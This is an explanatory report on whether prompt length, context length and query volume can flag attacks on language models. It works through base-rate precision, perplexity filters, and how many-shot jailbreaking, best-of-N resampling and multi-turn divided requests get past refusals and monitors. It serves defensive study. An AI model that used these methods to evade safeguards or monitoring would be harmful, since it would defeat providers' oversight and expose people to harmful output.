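# Length and volume heuristics as signals of adversarial use of language models

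## What length and volume can tell a defender

Length and volume heuristics are rules that treat an unusually long input to a language model, or an unusually large number of requests, as a possible sign of attack. The idea is older than language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces intrusion detection back to a report by James P. Anderson, who suggested finding people using someone else's account by searching the system's logs for, among other things, "abnormal frequency of use" and "abnormal volume of data reference". A provider can easily measure length and volume without reading what anybody wrote, and can set a numerical limit on either. How much the provider can infer about intent from these measurements depends on how attackers behave and, even more, on how everyone else does.

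### What providers count

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for one of its 2026 models, equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words, compared with about 750,000 for older Claude models. Anthropic introduced the newer tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and warned customers that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. So the same 100,000-token limit that flagged documents over about 75,000 words with the older tokenizer flags documents over about 55,500 words with the newer one.

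The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. At the start of 2023 it was around 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024); most current Claude models accept a million. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what fills it: the developer's standing instructions, the whole conversation so far, attached documents and images, the definitions of any tools the model can call, the results those tools return, and the reply itself. Each new turn is added to the earlier ones, so the total grows during a conversation.

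"Length" can mean the length of the prompt, which is what the user has just submitted, or the total context, which is everything sent to the model in the request. A programmer three hours into a session with a coding agent (a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools as it goes) may type a twelve-word message, while the request that reaches the provider holds several hundred thousand tokens of source files and test output. This request is one of the shortest of the day by prompt length but one of the longest by total context.

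A provider can also count queries, either per account or across the whole service. Providers limit how quickly developers and businesses can use a model through its API, an interface for programs. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, which apply to a whole organisation. OpenAI sets its limits per organisation and project, and Google per project. An "account" may therefore belong to one hobbyist or to a company with a million customers.

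Anthropic's standard rate limits are high, ranging from 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute depending on the model and the customer's tier, though new organisations may start lower. Tokens read from a cache don't count toward the input limit, so an organisation allowed 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. Cached tokens do count toward the context window. The same request can therefore have two very different token counts, and a rule has to specify which one it uses.

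### Four threats and their expected signs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as "misuse enablement", attacks meant to get around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. Defenders look at prompt length on the theory that disguising a request, or arguing a model out of a refusal, takes extra words. They also look at the number of attempts, because someone probing for a weakness will usually fail a few times first.

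Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long context with made-up dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anthropic tested prompts with up to 256 of these dialogues and found that harmful answers became more frequent once the number passed a certain point. The expected sign of an attack is a long total context. The case for using length as a signal is firmer here than for ordinary jailbreaks because the attack depends on the number of dialogues.

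Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy it or some of its abilities. The usual method is distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which is legitimate when the provider has authorised it. Training a copy takes many examples, so defenders watch the number of queries.

Resource exhaustion is use that drains a service's computing capacity or its owner's money. All three quantities measure this harm directly, which is why *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, guidance from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, recommends limits on both input size and request rate.

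### What a flag is worth

A threshold rule flags or blocks whatever exceeds a set length, count or rate. Its detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests, accounts or time windows that it flags. Anyone who has to act on the flags also wants to know the rule's precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is adversarial.

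Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a rule catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the legitimate requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The rule catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags just 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, but only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours to find those 90 attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 0.99%, because nearly all the flags would still come from legitimate requests.

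The likelihood ratio measures what the rule itself contributes. For a rule that flags lengths above a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{LR}(t)=\frac{P(\text{length}>t\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{length}>t\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The numerator is the detection rate and the denominator the false-positive rate. For a rule on queries, the count takes the place of the length. If $\pi$ is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged request is an attack:

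$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\mathrm{LR}(t)$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 1 to 111. For half the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 9,999. At the same detection rate, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks with similar numbers. A small installation might write a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion record, only 66% of its alarms would be genuine at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 records, and about 2% at one per 1,000. Axelsson expected a security officer in that position to learn to ignore the alarms.

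The precision of measured detectors of attacks on language models also depends on how common attacks are. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Its stronger fine-tuned detector has a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. All three figures imply the same likelihood ratio, about 75. This detector reads the text, which a length rule does not. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven security testing, describes cruder pattern-matching tools that flag about 90% of successful jailbreaks and 30% of harmless replies, a likelihood ratio of only 3. If 5% of attempts succeed, about six of every seven jailbreaks that these tools report are false positives.

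The ratio for a length rule can be below 1. If, to use invented figures, 5% of legitimate requests and only 2% of attacks exceeded 50,000 tokens, the ratio would be 0.4, and a long request would be *less* suspicious than an average one. The denominator, the share of legitimate requests over the threshold, also changes over time. When context windows held 4,000 tokens, no legitimate request could exceed 50,000. Now many can, so a 50,000-token threshold has become less useful since requests were first able to cross it, unless attacks have lengthened at least as much.

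Research papers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't take the base rate into account, so a detector with a high AUC can still have very poor precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes a detector that scores an agent's session by which tools it called and by ten behavioural features, including the number of steps and the length of what the tools returned. Its AUC is 0.879. With a threshold fixed on training data and attackers in control of 2% of sessions, its precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, which corresponds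 to a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117, so a length rule's precision on one provider's customers may not hold for another's. They audited eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Precision measured on such a mixture is close to meaningless for a service where attacks are rare.

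A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as requests or days of account activity. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random, an account that sends 300 of them a day would be flagged at least once on 95% of days. A length rule's errors aren't random, because they repeatedly affect people who work with long documents.

How precise a flag needs to be depends on what action it triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, notes that a callback before a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. It also recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates, because defenders rarely know the true one. The rule in the example cuts a million requests to about ten thousand and keeps 90 of the 100 attacks, so it is a decent way to choose where to run a slower and more expensive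 check, but it would be indefensible as grounds for suspending accounts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in conventional systems, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

### Three jobs a limit can do

When a user exceeds a limit on length or volume, that can be evidence of intent, and how useful the evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio and the base rate. A limit can also cap the damage or make an attack take more money or effort, and it can do either without the defender having to distinguish attackers from customers.

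A cap on prompt length can stop an attack even if long prompts are no evidence of bad intent. Anthropic observed that the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely would be to shorten the context window, but it preferred to look for another solution because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. Spending limits also work regardless of intent. On the lowest of its three standard paid tiers, Anthropic pauses an organisation's access once it has spent $500 in a month, which limits the loss whether the cause is a thief with a stolen key or a bug in the customer's own program.

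A rate limit that works can look like a failure of detection. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) ran attack scenarios against successive layers of defence. At one layer, a rate limit on each network address stopped multi-step probing in three categories of attack (prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and leakage of the system's instructions) so early that the monitoring engine had nothing to observe and raised no findings. Findings were predicted there, so their absence counted as three false negatives, and recall (the detection rate) was 0.75.

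OWASP's *Input threats* describes rate limiting as a way to slow attacks down. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute, perhaps long enough for someone to notice. At 1,000 requests a minute, the bottom of Anthropic's standard range, the same attack would take ten minutes. A limit high enough for ordinary business traffic therefore barely slows an attack of that size, and neither limit slows an attack that succeeds on the first try.

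The same limit can still protect capacity very well. OpenAI refuses some traffic that is within its per-minute limits because the volume has risen too quickly, and advises customers above a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This protects the servers from a deliberate flood, but it also blocks requests from a company whose new product has just become popular, and the provider can't tell the two apart from the refusal alone.

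## Ordinary jailbreaks: prompt length and number of attempts

In 2023, jailbreaks tended to be longer than other prompts. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites or in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for the rest, and grew longer from month to month. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

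These figures are out of date. On FlowGPT, one of the websites in the collection, about 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5. Many instructed the model at length to play a character without rules. The best-known character is DAN, short for "do anything now".

### Why a longer average doesn't make a good rule

If jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, regular prompts averaged about 370. To set a threshold, a provider needs to know what share of each group exceeds a given length, which the averages don't show. Average length also varied widely among the eleven largest families of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues identified, from 328 to 1,122 tokens, so at least one family was shorter on average than the regular prompts.

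A worked example shows how much the two groups can overlap. Suppose that lengths in both follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure). A 1.5-fold difference in average length then puts the curves ln 1.5, or about 0.41, standard deviations apart. The chance that a random jailbreak is longer than a random regular prompt, which is the AUC, is

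$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.41}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.61$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of about 2,300 tokens would flag 1% of the regular prompts and 2.7% of the jailbreaks, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. With one attack in every 10,000 requests, about one flag in 3,650 would be correct. If the standard deviation were half as large, a threshold with the same false-positive rate would still catch only 6.5% of the jailbreaks.

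The spread of lengths matters as much as the gap between the averages. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which evaluates how models handle encoded prompts, compares harmful prompts averaging 86.0 characters with harmless ones averaging 73.8. Length alone separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.654. This separation is better than in the example above, although the averages differ by only 17%, presumably because lengths vary less within each set. Even so, a randomly chosen harmless prompt would be longer than a randomly chosen harmful one about a third of the time.

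The 2023 study also compared jailbreaks with regular prompts that somebody had thought worth publishing, which are a poor stand-in for everyday traffic such as one-line questions and pasted documents. A ten-page contract runs to more than 6,000 tokens, so a 555-token jailbreak is short on a service where people upload contracts. Describing a character for ChatGPT to play in a game or story takes many words even when the purpose is harmless, and Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts of this kind.

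### Combining length with perplexity

Length can be more useful in combination with another measurement. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English scores low. Some attacks append a suffix that a program has assembled token by token to defeat a model's refusals, and these suffixes usually look like gibberish and score very high.

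In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with machine-made suffixes, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from question-answering, instruction, coding and chat datasets. Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly single words and short phrases containing code, formulas, misspellings or foreign words. A perplexity threshold on its own would therefore produce many false alarms.

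Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. They judged it by its $F_2$ score, which combines precision with the detection rate and gives more weight to the latter:

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms, so a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm. On the test data, the best threshold on perplexity alone, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the two-feature classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The published scores imply that it raised about one false alarm on roughly 26,000 harmless prompts.

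Length helped because many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short, so the classifier could discount their scores. Suffix attacks were longer because each contained a complete request followed by the suffix, but they were still short. The suffixes started out as 20 exclamation marks, so a whole attack was probably a few dozen tokens long, and a rule flagging prompts over 2,000 tokens would have missed it. The human-written jailbreaks were longer but fluent, and both their length and their perplexity were within the range of ordinary prompts.

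More recent tests confirm that perplexity catches a narrow class of attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that measures perplexity over short stretches of a prompt, using twelve families of jailbreaks and four open models from 2023 and 2024. The filter caught an average of 8.5% to 17.1% of attacks across the families, depending on the model, when its threshold was set to flag 1% of real users' prompts. On three of the models, it caught every attack in one suffix family. That family alone accounts for 8.3 percentage points of the average, which is about half or more of the total on those three models.

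Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds didn't transfer well from research datasets to real users. When they set the filter to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 17% of real users' prompts. Alon and Kamfonas also tested mostly on curated data, so their very low false-alarm rate would probably be higher on a public chatbot.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreaks written in fluent prose, most of them from public sources, on six newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A perplexity filter run at five settings detected no jailbreaks in 3,000 records. The filter didn't use length, but adding it would probably have made little difference, since the two-feature classifier had also missed every human-written jailbreak in its test. The choice of model mattered much more. With no added defence,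 four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

Attacks can also be short. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported an average success rate of 89% across 18 open models, using what they called "remarkably concise" additions to the request. A harmful question with a short addition is about as long as an ordinary question, so a length threshold can't separate the two.

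Other surface features can help a detector that already reads the text. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) combined a fine-tuned language model with rules based on the wording and sentence structure of known attacks. On a dataset outside the model's training data, the rules raised the detection rate from 77.9% to 84.3%. On data similar to the training set, they raised it from 93.3% to 98.6%, but precision fell from 99.6% to 98.0%. Such rules are more specific than a length threshold, but people have to write new ones as attacks change.

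### Length as a confounder in tests of detectors

A detector that analyzes a prompt or the model's internal activity may be responding mainly to length. This can happen when researchers build a test in a way that makes the attacks and the comparison examples differ in length. Length is then a confounder, and the detector scores well on the test but may fail on real traffic, where that difference may not exist.

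*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, describes an extreme case. Ozmen and Majumdar had one model attack four models, including a copy of itself, in 7,525 conversations that started with background topics and escalated gradually towards a forbidden request. Each conversation ended when a third model judged that the attack had succeeded, or after eight turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. They converted every message into a list of numbers representing its content, so that each conversation traced a path. They then trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones using features of the path, such as its total length and how direct it was, and reached an AUC of 0.991.

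Nearly all of that came from conversation length. Failed attacks ran for all eight turns by design, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs left the AUC almost unchanged, because the path gets longer with every turn and so carries the same information. Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 conversations that had reached six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

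They also estimated how much of the original result was due to length. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of $A$ corresponds to a separation between the curves of

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

This gives 3.35 for the original test and 0.74 for the best result at equal length. The squares of independent contributions to the separation add up, so length contributed $\sqrt{3.35^2-0.74^2}$, or about 3.27, and accounts for 95% of the squared separation.

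The experiment included no harmless conversations, so it can't show how well the method would tell attackers from customers. Successful attacks also tended to be shorter than failed ones, the opposite of what the usual heuristic assumes. A rule that flagged conversations of eight turns would have caught every failed attack but missed most of the successful ones.

Researchers can run a length-matched test by cutting conversations to the same length or by pairing each attack with a harmless example of similar length. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used the second method in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as detectors of malicious instructions planted in the text an agent reads. In the standard test, a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of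 the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a harmless notice of similar length and the same format, placed at the same point in the same task. The baseline's AUC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.65. Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 98% of these harmless look-alikes in applications they had seen during training. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Matching on length can therefore produce a better detector as well as a fairer test.

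An easier check is to report how well length alone does on the same data. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe for harmful inputs on a Mistral model beat length by only 2.5 percentage points of AUC. Such a small margin makes the probe's AUC weak evidence that it was detecting harm, though it doesn't prove that the probe was measuring length, since two different signals can produce similar scores. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* warns against relying on a common statistical check, in which researchers shuffle the labels at random to see whether a result could be due to chance. This check can show that something separates harmful from harmless prompts, but not whether that something is length.

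### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within }n\text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
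| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 is not very safe against an attacker who keeps asking, because the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 tries.

In practice, $p$ varies from one request to another. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested 159 harmful requests by submitting many variations of each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a single attempt with the original wording succeeded for 0.6% of the requests. With variations, 41% succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If $p$ were the same for every request, the 41% figure would imply a $p$ of about 0.53%, and over 99% of requests would have succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The measured success rate rose much more slowly, as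 one would expect if some requests get through easily and others hardly ever do.

The increase was nevertheless predictable. On many of the models it roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cuts $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ roughly in half. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A provider can use the same approach to estimate how much protection a limit on attempts would give without running the full number of attacks.

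For these 2024 models, the limit would have had to be low. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the jailbreaks found within 10,000 attempts appeared within the first 100. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strict limit of 100 attempts per request would have reduced the success rate from 78% to 41%. That reduction is worthwhile, but many attacks would still have succeeded.

It would also be hard to enforce by counting all queries. Even at Anthropic's lowest standard rate limit, 100 attempts take six seconds. An ordinary business could easily send that many requests in the same time, so the count is almost useless for telling jailbreak attempts from normal use.

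Some attacks also need very few attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that a successful prompt worked again about 20% of the time. At that rate, someone reusing a known jailbreak has a 67% chance of success within five tries and an 89% chance within ten. In Ozmen and Majumdar's experiment, a successful attack took 3.3 turns on average, plus at most two exchanges that the attacking model discarded, or about five requests in all. The models in that experiment were fairly easy to break, but no practical limit on total queries would have stopped these attacks.

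### Counting refused or flagged requests

The number of failed attempts is usually a better sign of an attack than the number of requests. An attacker with a 1% chance per try will fail 99 times, on average, before succeeding. The model will openly refuse many of those attempts, and a separate safety classifier may flag others. A typical customer can send the same number of requests and trigger hardly any refusals.

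Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer sends 300 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of them, or 0.6 a day on average. An attacker also sends 300 requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts, and the classifier flags half of those attempts. Both accounts have the same query count, but the attacker's has about 50 flags and the customer's usually has none or one. If the classifier's errors were independent, the customer would reach ten flags on fewer than one day in a billion. Adding up an account's flags therefore turns a weak signal from each request into a very strong one.

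The errors aren't independent, however. A toxicologist, a crime novelist or a security tester may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of such a person's 300 daily requests, the account will get at least ten flags on more than 90% of days. Some of the most-flagged users will be legitimate specialists, so a high count is a better reason for human review than for automatic suspension.

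An attacker is also harder to detect in a larger account. A company that sends a million requests a day for its own customers would receive about 2,000 false flags at the original rate of 0.2%. Random variation alone would move that total by about 45 from day to day, so 50 extra flags from one attacker would be hard to notice. Tracking the flagged share of requests instead wouldn't help, because the attacker would raise it only from 0.2% to 0.205%. The provider needs a way to distinguish the company's individual users, or the company has to count each user's flags itself.

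A refusal comes from the model under attack, so a jailbreak that works on the first try leaves no refusal to count, but a separate classifier can still flag it. The count also depends on whether the provider tracks a single conversation or the whole account. In Ozmen and Majumdar's experiment, the attacking model could delete a refused exchange from the conversation and try a new wording. A monitor that read only the remaining conversation would miss the refusal, but the provider could still find it in the account's logs.

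Adding up suspicion works only if individual requests look at least slightly suspicious. Pratap and colleagues tested a related method, a monitor that keeps a running score during a conversation:

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for turn $i$, which is positive if the turn looks more typical of an attack than of harmless use. The monitor raises an alarm when the total $G_i$ reaches a threshold. The researchers ran it on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker split a harmful request into steps over four turns. On average, 42.1% of the attacks succeeded, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful ones.

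The score didn't build up because the individual steps looked too much like ordinary questions. All four models that had refused all 100 single-prompt jailbreaks complied with some of these divided requests, with success rates ranging from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Four turns is a short record, and counting over weeks of an account's activity would give a provider much more data. But a longer record won't help if an attacker's requests are no more likely to be flagged than anyone else's.

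## Long contexts and many-shot jailbreaking

Length should be a more useful signal for many-shot jailbreaking than for ordinary jailbreaks, because the attacker must put many made-up exchanges before the real request. However, later research found that long inputs can also weaken a model's refusals when the added text is harmless or meaningless.

### How examples can outweigh safety training

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. If the input lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, the model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate.

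Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to continue a pattern in its prompt. Each example, or "shot", pairs a question that the model would normally refuse with an answer that complies. The examples make the model more likely to comply with the next request, despite its safety training. A handful of examples usually isn't enough to overcome this training, but hundreds can be.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, observed this shift inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded each model's internal activity for a fixed harmful question while increasing the number of preceding examples from 1 to 16. With one example, the activity resembled that for other harmful requests. It moved steadily towards the pattern for harmless requests as the number of examples grew, and at 16 it was entirely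 on the harmless side. They argue that reading the examples has roughly the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Their mathematical derivation relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it is weaker evidence than the measured shift.

### The 2024 study and its power law

Anthropic tested the attack in 2024 on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all since superseded. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. The attack had more difficulty with requests for harmful written answers. The table gives the share of these requests that succeeded on Claude 2.0. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example, and the other lengths in the table are estimates based on that per-example figure.

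| Examples | Approximate tokens | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 11,000 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 44,000 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 70,000 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The number of examples an attack needs depends on its goal. About eight were enough to get Claude 2.0 to insult the user more than half the time. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with another published jailbreak also reduced the number required. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples than smaller ones, probably because they were better at in-context learning.

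Anthropic found that the likelihood of a harmful answer followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value falls as the number of examples $n$ grows, and $K$ is the level it approaches when $n$ is very large. If $K$ is zero, the graph is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. The formula resembles the one Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, except that $n$ counts examples instead of attempts.

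A worked example with invented figures shows how to extrapolate from it. Suppose that $K$ is zero and that the left side is 3.0 with 4 examples and 1.5 with 16. For a one-word answer, these values correspond to typical probabilities of $e^{-3.0}$, or 5%, and $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. Four times as many examples halved the value, so $4^{\alpha}=2$, which gives $\alpha=0.5$ and $C=6$. The formula then predicts

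$$P(256)\approx e^{-6/\sqrt{256}}=e^{-0.375}\approx 69\%$$

Reaching 90% would take about 3,240 examples. At 50 tokens each, that is 162,000 tokens, which could not fit in a 4,000-token context window but fits easily in a million-token one.

With the same figures, reducing $\alpha$ or raising $K$ would be a more lasting defence than raising $C$. If training doubled $C$, the attacker would need four times as many examples, or about 650,000 tokens, which would still fit in the context window. If training halved $\alpha$, the attacker would need about 10.5 million examples, far more than any current window could hold. Raising $K$ to 0.5 would keep the probability below 61% however many examples the attacker added.

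For long written answers, the formula can't be converted into a success rate this way. It gives the probability of one wording, which is always tiny, while an attacker would accept any of a huge number of harmful answers. It is still useful for comparing defences, because it can show a trend before any attack has succeeded.

### Why defences must preserve in-context learning

Performance on harmless tasks also improves according to a power law as the number of examples grows. Anthropic found this by giving the model underlying Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six sets of questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, and measuring the probability of the desired answer.

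Anthropic offered a simplified account of why this might happen. Suppose that the model extracts a signal $v_i$ from each example and averages them:

$$h_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Individual examples vary, but as their number grows, the average settles towards a stable value that represents the task. The variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the probability of an answer depends smoothly on that average, the expected probability approaches its limit at the same rate:

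$$\mathbb{E}[P_n]\approx P_\infty+\frac{c}{n}$$

where $P_\infty$ is the limit and $c$ is a constant. Nothing in this derivation depends on whether the examples are harmful. It predicts an exponent of exactly 1, while the measured exponents varied, so at best it explains the general shape of the curve.

If harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, suppressing it would also damage ordinary uses. For example, a company might show a model 200 support tickets with the correct category for each, then ask it to sort a new one. A defence has to let the model learn from those tickets while preventing it from learning to comply with harmful requests. A length limit can't separate the two cases, because a jailbreak prompt may be the same length as the support ticket prompt.

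### Fine-tuning and removing role markers

Anthropic first tried fine-tuning, but wrote in its summary of the research that this had "merely delayed the jailbreak". Ordinary safety training increased $C$ without reducing $\alpha$, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. Training on many-shot attacks paired with harmless responses had the same effect. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, and in tests with up to 30, harmful answers still became more likely as the number of examples grew.

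Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success by combining fine-tuning with input sanitisation. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's. Sanitisation removes these markers from the user's input, so an attacker has to label the invented speakers some other way. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with the real markers, attacks with substitute labels, and ordinary chats. Each attack in the training data ended with a proper response from the assistant.

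They then tested each defence with as many examples as would reliably fit in the model's 8,192-token context window (28 for one set of questions and 48 for the others). The table gives the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate.

| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
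| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Sanitisation was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults, although GPT-4, the other judge, gave 54% rather than 73%. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets and substantially flattened the power law, which Anthropic's training had failed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the substitute labels in their training data. Their training attacks were also much longer than Anthropic's, with up to 65 examples, which may have helped.

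The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples. In one test, the model had to infer from examples alone that it should label each digit in a string of zeros and ones as even or odd, and it did so as well as the original model. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

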